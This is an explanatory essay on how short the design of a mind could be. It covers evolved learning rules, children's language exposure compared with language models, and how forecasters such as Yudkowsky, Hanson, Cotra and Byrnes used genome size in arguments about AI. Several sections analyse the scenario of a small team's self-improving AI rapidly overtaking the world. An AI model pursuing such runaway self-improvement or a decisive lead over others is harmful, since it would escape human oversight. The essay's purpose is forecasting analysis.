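The evolved rule worked in new mazes, including large ones. On the larger mazes it did better than a standard network with memory, which had more than 20,000 evolved numbers and kept its connections fixed during life, but on the smallest mazes the standard network did slightly better. The compressed rule also outperformed the full version, which had separate numbers for every connection, perhaps because the search is easier with fewer numbers to adjust. Shrinking the network until its genome had only 707 numbers made performance much worse, but it also left fewer connections that could learn.

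This is better evidence than the earlier simulations provided that a small genome can contain a useful learning rule. But all the test mazes came from the same generator, and the animals always had the same senses and movements, so a rule that learns mazes in eight attempts may be useless for anything else.

Some searches have aimed for more general rules. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The search used only toy problems, but the rule also worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

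*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents a much stronger rule. Its abstract, quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, describes a search that used the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than every existing rule, including those designed by people. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it also worked on three sets of games not used in the search, and a version discovered using a more varied set of environments did better still. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, notes that human programmers had until then done most of the work of designing such algorithms.

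The success of this rule is only weak evidence that good learning rules are short. The rule is a neural network, which takes four megabytes per million weights at 32 bits each. Like other trained networks, it may have a much shorter description given the program and games that produced it. But the search selected for high scores and did not particularly favor compact rules. The search also tested the rule only on games, where the computer can calculate the reward exactly.

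### How much text a child needs

The most obvious difference between language models and people is how much language they need. At the earlier figure of 15,000 words a day, a person hears about 99 million words by the age of 18. The table compares this with the amount of text used to train several models, counting each token as three-quarters of a word.

| Learner | Words | Compared with an 18-year-old |
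|---|---|---|
| A person at 18 | 99 million | 1 |
| GPT-2, trained with llm.c | 7.5 billion | 76 times |
| GPT-3 | 225 billion | 2,300 times |
| A model trained on ten trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion | 76,000 times |

Part of this gap is weak evidence about efficiency, because a large model needs extra text to learn more languages and technical subjects than any one person knows. But GPT-2 needed 76 times as many words as an 18-year-old and still has a much weaker command of language.

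One explanation is that people start with more innate knowledge, and prequential coding gives a rough idea of how much that could help. If one learner has *G* bits of useful built-in knowledge, an ideal learner like AIXI that lacks it would need at most about *G* extra bits to encode the same data. If *G* is one megabyte, or eight million bits, and the ideal learner at first needs two extra bits per word, it catches up after at most four million words, or about nine months of listening.

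One estimate puts the genome's functional sequence at 63 megabytes. Even if all of it contained knowledge about language, it would be equivalent to only about 250 million words on the same assumption, or 3% of the text in the GPT-2 example. So a lack of innate knowledge couldn't explain the gap if the artificial learner were otherwise ideal.

However, real learners are far from ideal. A little innate knowledge could spare them a search they do badly, and so help much more than its length in bits suggests. A better learning rule could have the same effect, and by the earlier estimates, a hundred such rules would fit in eight kilobytes. So the brain may well have something important that current training code lacks, but the data gap doesn't show that the missing part is long.

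Children may make up the difference by acting on the world and getting responses from adults, which neither text nor still pictures provide. Vision may explain less of their advantage, even though it supplies far more raw data than speech. Qiu and colleagues found that text contains much more learnable structure than images do, at least for the models they trained.

Training a model repeatedly on the same small set of text is unlikely to close the gap, because Qiu and colleagues' measure predicts that models trained this way gradually overfit. A fairer comparison would give a model the sights, sounds and conversations of one childhood, let it act and get replies, and then test it against children of the same age.

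A language model can learn from its training text to reproduce solutions it couldn't have discovered, much as a child can be taught calculus. Language models therefore show that short code can produce very broad abilities when a written record of human knowledge already exists. AlphaZero shows that short code can sometimes work without such a record, but so far the clearest examples are in domains where a computer can generate the experience and check the result.

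## How AI forecasters have used the argument

Forecasters argued about how short the design for a mind could be long before they could count the lines of code in a working language model. The best-known exchange was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated online in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of the in-person debate. The two disagreed about whether a small team could build an AI that improves its own design so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky used the size of the genome as one step in his argument that this could happen.

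### Ten insights in a basement

In Yudkowsky's scenario, which goes by the borrowed name "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team finds a few deep ideas, adds them to what other researchers have published, and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself. The scenario is plausible only if few ideas are missing. Yudkowsky used the genome to argue that the brain can't depend on very many.

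He estimated that at most 75 of the genome's 750 megabytes aren't junk, which agrees well with later estimates of the functional sequence. He added that the cortex has 52 major areas on each side, which anatomists can tell apart by their local structure, and that this doesn't look very complicated. He concluded that building a mind probably doesn't take a thousand deep mathematical insights, and guessed that it takes about ten.

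But the number ten doesn't come from the bytes. Yudkowsky took Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning as an example of one insight. He then looked at what an encyclopedia of cognitive science could and couldn't explain, and guessed how many more ideas of that size would fill the gap. He described this as one of the more intuitive parts of his case. (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* leaves out a negative at this point, so Yudkowsky appears to expect a thousand insights.)

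He also used the chimpanzee version of the argument. Brain scans show almost the same areas in humans and chimpanzees, and five million years was too little time to evolve complex new brain mechanisms. Whatever humans gained must therefore have been a small addition, yet chimpanzees do no science. A larger brain or a longer childhood could also explain this difference in ability.

A machine with the right design would have other advantages. Yudkowsky compared a laptop's two billion cycles per second with a neuron's 200 or so. If a computer could do a brain's work a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it could get most of the knowledge it needed from the Internet. The comparison of cycle rates overstates the laptop's advantage, because billions of neurons work at once and a processor does very little in one cycle.

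### Hanson's case for content

Hanson expected machines to take over most thinking eventually, but he doubted that a few insights would be enough. In his view, a mind is powerful because it contains a vast number of useful facts, routines and strategies, and its overall architecture matters much less. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from everything already in it.

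Part of the disagreement is about words. Hanson would call a million small improvements to a brain "content", while Yudkowsky might call them "architecture". Either way, the improvements would take a long time to accumulate. The substantive disagreement is over whether one or two additions could make a mind vastly more powerful.

Hanson's main example from AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved at first, then slowed down, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then built Cyc, an enormous collection of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc hadn't taken off after many years of work, which counts against the theory behind it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary written for Overcoming Bias after the debate, Hanson answered that Cyc might still have too little content, or the wrong kind. That could be true, but without an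 estimate of how much content is enough, no failure of Cyc could count against his view.

Hanson's historical evidence is stronger. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team used its own tools in its work, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outcompeting the rest of the industry. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because better tools didn't improve their users' brains, so the gains didn't feed back strongly enough into further gains.

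Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species can pass on enough of it, and that chimpanzees couldn't copy humans the way neighbouring peoples copied the first farmers. Hanson attributed much of human ability to sources other than DNA, as did Hallquist, who objected that the genome doesn't limit what a brain learns.

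Hanson also suggested that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, he answered that many roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence. This doesn't explain why an ape raised among people never becomes a scientist. Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, who picked up human skills by watching researchers teach his mother but went no further.

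Language models partly fit both positions. The code that trains them is short, and they absorb written knowledge without anyone entering it by hand, much as Yudkowsky expected. But their abilities depend on a huge amount of that knowledge, as Hanson's view predicts, and on more computing power than would fit in a basement.

### What human evolution suggests about the next step

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, relied mainly on the course of human evolution. He asked how much each improvement in a mind helps to produce the next, and compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size, a *k* of 0.5 turns one improvement into two in total, and a *k* of 0.9 turns it into ten. With a *k* of 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth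 is 117 times the size of the original improvement.

Evolution provides some evidence that improvements don't quickly become harder to find. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were of little further use, selection should favour a smaller brain. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky also saw no sign that each step towards modern humans took ten times as long as the one before.

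He then argued that whatever was easy for evolution should be easier for engineers. A gene that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and it has only a 6% chance of spreading. An engineer can also plan a whole wheel in advance, while evolution can only reach one through intermediate forms that each survive, which is why it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel.

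This is a good reason to think that the last step, from something like a chimpanzee to something like a human, needn't be hard. It is weaker evidence about how much work is needed in total, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution has a long head start. Evolution also tested its designs in the real world on enormous numbers of animals at once, while engineers usually have to pay for each experiment.

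Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, criticized a similar argument, that AI will pass from the level of the slowest humans to that of the smartest almost immediately because their brains are nearly identical. She compared this to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon, but someone who has just built an equally slow car won't necessarily have a rocket soon. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the brain's design.

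Grace's objection applies less directly to chimpanzees, because they aren't damaged humans. She accepts that the gap between chimpanzees and humans probably reflects improvements in design. But if ability varies widely among humans, AI could still take a long time to get from a chimpanzee's level to that of the best scientists.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that removing the redundancy in the genome would shrink it to about 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes to roughly a million lines of code.

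Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is close to current estimates of the size of the functional genome, although he calculated it differently. Ordinary compression probably wouldn't shrink the full sequence that far, because old copies of transposable elements have mutated in different ways and no longer match. He assigned half of those bytes to the brain, but that share is only a guess.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome specifies proteins and the conditions under which cells make them, not the design of a brain. A brain emerges from their interactions in a growing body. Nobody can work out its circuits from the genome sequence, so knowing the sequence's length doesn't help anyone build them.

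Myers is right about the difficulty, but his objection does little to change the limit on innate information, because the egg and physics probably add little to the description. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 25 million bytes of DNA like source code of the same length that a programmer could write and test.

Writing a million lines of code would be a lot of work even if the programmers already knew what to write. At Turing's pace, sixty people would need about nine years to write 25 million bytes.

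### The genome anchor

In a 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human genome to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI. This "genome anchor", one of several biological comparisons in her forecast, assumes that the AI has about as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the genome has bytes.

The anchor treats evolution as the training process. Evolution adjusts a genome, waits to see how the resulting animal does, and adjusts again. The feedback on each change is therefore very slow. Cotra's term for the corresponding delay in AI training was the horizon, meaning how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change helped. If *P* is the number of parameters, *s* the number of training examples per parameter, *H* the horizon in seconds and *F* the number of operations the AI performs per second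 of experience, the total is roughly

C = P × s × H × F.

The calculation is easier to follow with round numbers, although Cotra used ranges of values and a more detailed rule for the number of examples. A model with 750 million parameters, ten examples for each parameter, a horizon of one year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) and 10¹⁶ operations per second (a high but reasonable figure for a brain) would take about 2.4 × 10³³ operations to train. That is more than 300 trillion times as many as the GPT-2 training run described earlier.

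| Parameters | Horizon | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750 million (raw genome) | One year | 2.4 × 10³³ |
| 63 million (functional genome) | One year | 2.0 × 10³² |
| 750 million | One second | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

Leaving out the junk DNA reduces the training compute by a factor of about 12, while shortening the horizon from one year to one second reduces it by a factor of about 30 million. The result depends much more on the horizon than on genome size. A one-year horizon makes sense for an outer search that scores each design by how well it learns over a long period, but would be far too long for a system that gets feedback on every word it predicts.

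Treating bytes as parameters is also different from claiming that the code is short. At two to four bytes each, 750 million parameters make a file of 1.5 to 3 gigabytes. More importantly, training sets the parameters, whereas people write the code. A system with 750 million parameters and one with a thousand times as many could both use the same few hundred kilobytes of code.

Yudkowsky inferred from the genome's small size that a team might soon understand the brain's design. Cotra's anchor also starts from the small genome but assumes that nobody understands the design, so a computer has to find it by trial and error, using an enormous amount of computation. Both inferences are possible because the number of bytes in a design doesn't determine how hard it is to find.

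### From few bytes to few insights

An insight has no standard size. The 81-coefficient learning rule described earlier takes 81 bytes, and a full description of an important idea might take a kilobyte. At a kilobyte each, 25 megabytes could hold about 25,000 ideas. The genome's size therefore can't rule out a thousand insights, let alone show that only ten are missing.

Some of the 25 megabytes will hold routine details rather than insights. A commenter on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* suggests that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than a petabyte (a billion megabytes) containing ten insights and many descriptions of simple parts. To count insights, forecasters have to look at what the bytes do. The repeated circuits of the cortex suggest that some of the brain's design is simple, but the specific circuits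 of the brainstem and hypothalamus could include many separate tricks.

Engineers may also need fewer insights than evolution did, because they don't have to copy the brain. Yudkowsky thought the brain was a poor design in many ways and hoped to build something better. But departing from the brain's design weakens the argument from the genome, because the brain's description length is only a rough guide to the length of a very different design.

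### How a short program can be hard to find

Suppose the missing piece is a program of 100 bytes, or 800 bits. How long it takes to find by trial and error depends on whether partly correct versions work better than completely wrong ones. In the table, a searcher can recognize progress only after getting a whole block of bits right. Each total is the maximum number of candidates the searcher would have to test.

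| Bits that must be right together | Number of blocks | Candidates to test | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,600 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 20 | 40 | 42 million | 42 seconds |
| 40 | 20 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 8 months |
| 80 | 10 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 380 billion years |
| 800 | 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²²⁷ years |

The program is equally short in every row. Its length doesn't tell a forecaster which row applies.

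Learning algorithms are also slow to test. If each candidate has to train for a day on one chip, a thousand chips can test about 365,000 a year. Searching a single block of 20 bits could then take nearly three years, and searching all forty blocks could take 115 years. Smaller tests are faster, but an algorithm that does well on a small problem may do badly on a large one.

Evolution ran a much larger search. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. If each organism had tested one random program, evolution could have tried every program up to about 100 to 133 bits long, or 12 to 17 bytes. Zador's lower estimate of quadrillions of individuals would cover only about 50 bits. The functional genome is millions of times longer, so evolution must have built it through a long series of changes that were each useful or at least harmless.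 Human evolution is therefore evidence that a path of small steps to human intelligence exists, though the path may be very long.

Evolution may also have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky gives the example of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes much longer than five hours on average. The few who succeed will probably have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred. So if a step in evolution was very unlikely, the time it took is little evidence of how difficult it was. Yudkowsky thinks such a step is improbable between mice and humans, because the time was so short, but more plausible between spiders and lizards.

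A researcher who understands why an algorithm fails can often rule out millions of alternatives at once, and mathematics can make a block of 80 bits easy to find. The difficulty of the search then depends on how well researchers understand the problem rather than on the program's length. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that nobody could tell how hard it would be to build a mind once the problem was no longer confusing. It is also uncertain how long the confusion will last.

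### From an insight to a sudden jump

Even if only ten insights are missing and researchers find them easily, AI could still improve gradually. If each insight doubles a system's ability, all ten together improve it about a thousandfold, but no single discovery more than doubles it, and rivals have time to copy each one. If, however, the first nine are useless without the tenth, the whole improvement comes when researchers find the tenth.

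Yudkowsky thought the second pattern was at least partly right. He compared it to dialing a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't give 90% of the result. Hanson thought that very large insights were rare, and cited research that attributes most of the value of innovation to many small improvements. Grace knew of very few cases in which one big insight had led to sharp progress in anything important. She was looking for jumps equal to at least 15 years of normal progress, and knew of about five from any cause.

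Hanson did accept one route to a sudden jump. If researchers could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, the copy would be nearly useless until it was accurate enough, and then it would work as well as a person. If computers were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies. He thought this timing was unlikely. The route has little to do with the genome, because a scan records the adult wiring directly.

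A jump in ability helps one team overtake the world only if it happens faster than others can catch up. A team with a 90-day lead is only 23% more capable than the next team if ability doubles every 300 days, but 512 times more capable if it doubles every ten days. The genome's size has no bearing on how quickly ability doubles or whether companies publish their results.

Many small insights could also have the effect of one large one if an AI found them quickly. At one per week, a thousand insights would take about 19 years. A commenter on Hanson's summary pointed out that an AI researcher might produce 10 or 100 times as many as the best human, and at 100 per week the same thousand would take ten weeks. Hanson answered a similar question in 2011 by saying that a large community sharing its improvements should still beat one isolated project. This is convincing if several companies have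 such systems at about the same time, but less so if one gets them months before the others.

### One algorithm or many

How quickly AI could improve may also depend on whether general intelligence is a single method or a collection of narrow skills. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses "compact" mostly to mean that a method isn't a combination of many narrower ones. This differs from having a short description, since AIXI has a one-line definition but isn't compact in this sense.

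If one efficient method works for most real problems, an improvement in prediction should help with chemistry, politics and chess alike. If general intelligence is a collection of specialized methods, each subject needs its own improvement, and progress should be slower. The essay argues that humans look more like a collection. Some people can recognize objects but not faces, and people with a very rare condition can recognize faces but not objects. Six-month-old infants distinguish monkey faces about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

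The evidence from infants is weak, because a general learner that sees mostly human faces would also become better at recognizing them, just as it would learn its family's language. Separate skills in an adult may likewise come from one learning method applied to different experiences.

A commenter describes this possibility as a general process that makes special-purpose ones. Such a process wouldn't transfer a chess player's knowledge of positions to another game, but a better version would help the player learn any new game. The essay's author replies that the collection theory was meant to describe something close to this, and that learning new subjects faster still wouldn't raise accuracy in all the subjects already learned.

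This third possibility fits the biological evidence best, and it separates the length of a design from the time it takes to become competent. The process that makes new skills could have a short description even if the skills themselves take up terabytes. If each of a thousand subjects took a week to learn, one machine would need 19 years to learn them all. A thousand copies could do it in a week if they could combine what they had learned. People can't merge their brains, so machines might need much less time to build a collection of skills that takes a civilization generations.

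### The missing core in 2026

Byrnes revived the basement scenario in 2025. He argued that human brains have a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and researchers still haven't discovered, and that a small group could make very rapid progress once it was found. This fits his view that much of the brain learns from scratch. On that view, the success of language models doesn't show that the brain's learning method is unnecessary, because the models are trained on text that brains produced.

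The strongest evidence for his view is that children need much less language than language models do. Humans also developed mathematics without existing texts to learn from. Brains show that a more data-efficient learner is physically possible, but the difference could come from several smaller advantages instead of one missing idea.

The main argument against him is that AI has kept improving without such a discovery. Developers have trained larger models on more data, added training on tasks that a computer can grade, and made many smaller changes to the process. Each new ability that appears this way is less likely to have required a missing insight. The models' weaknesses are also poor evidence for a missing insight, because several supposed limits of neural networks have disappeared with more training.

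This progress doesn't rule out a better algorithm, though. Researchers can make a method work with enormous resources while one that needs far fewer remains undiscovered. Its discovery would still matter, but its finders would have less of a lead than Yudkowsky's basement team because capable AI would already exist. Existing systems could also help competitors reproduce it. But the large data centres built for current models could give the new algorithm far more computing power than it needed, which would make a sudden improvement more likely.

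Most current forecasts rely on trends in what AI systems do, how much computation developers use or how quickly research is speeding up, none of which requires knowing the size of the genome. Arguments like Byrnes's still use the genome as a reason to think that a powerful learning method can have a compact description. But the genome doesn't indicate when someone might discover that method or how much an AI would improve as a result.
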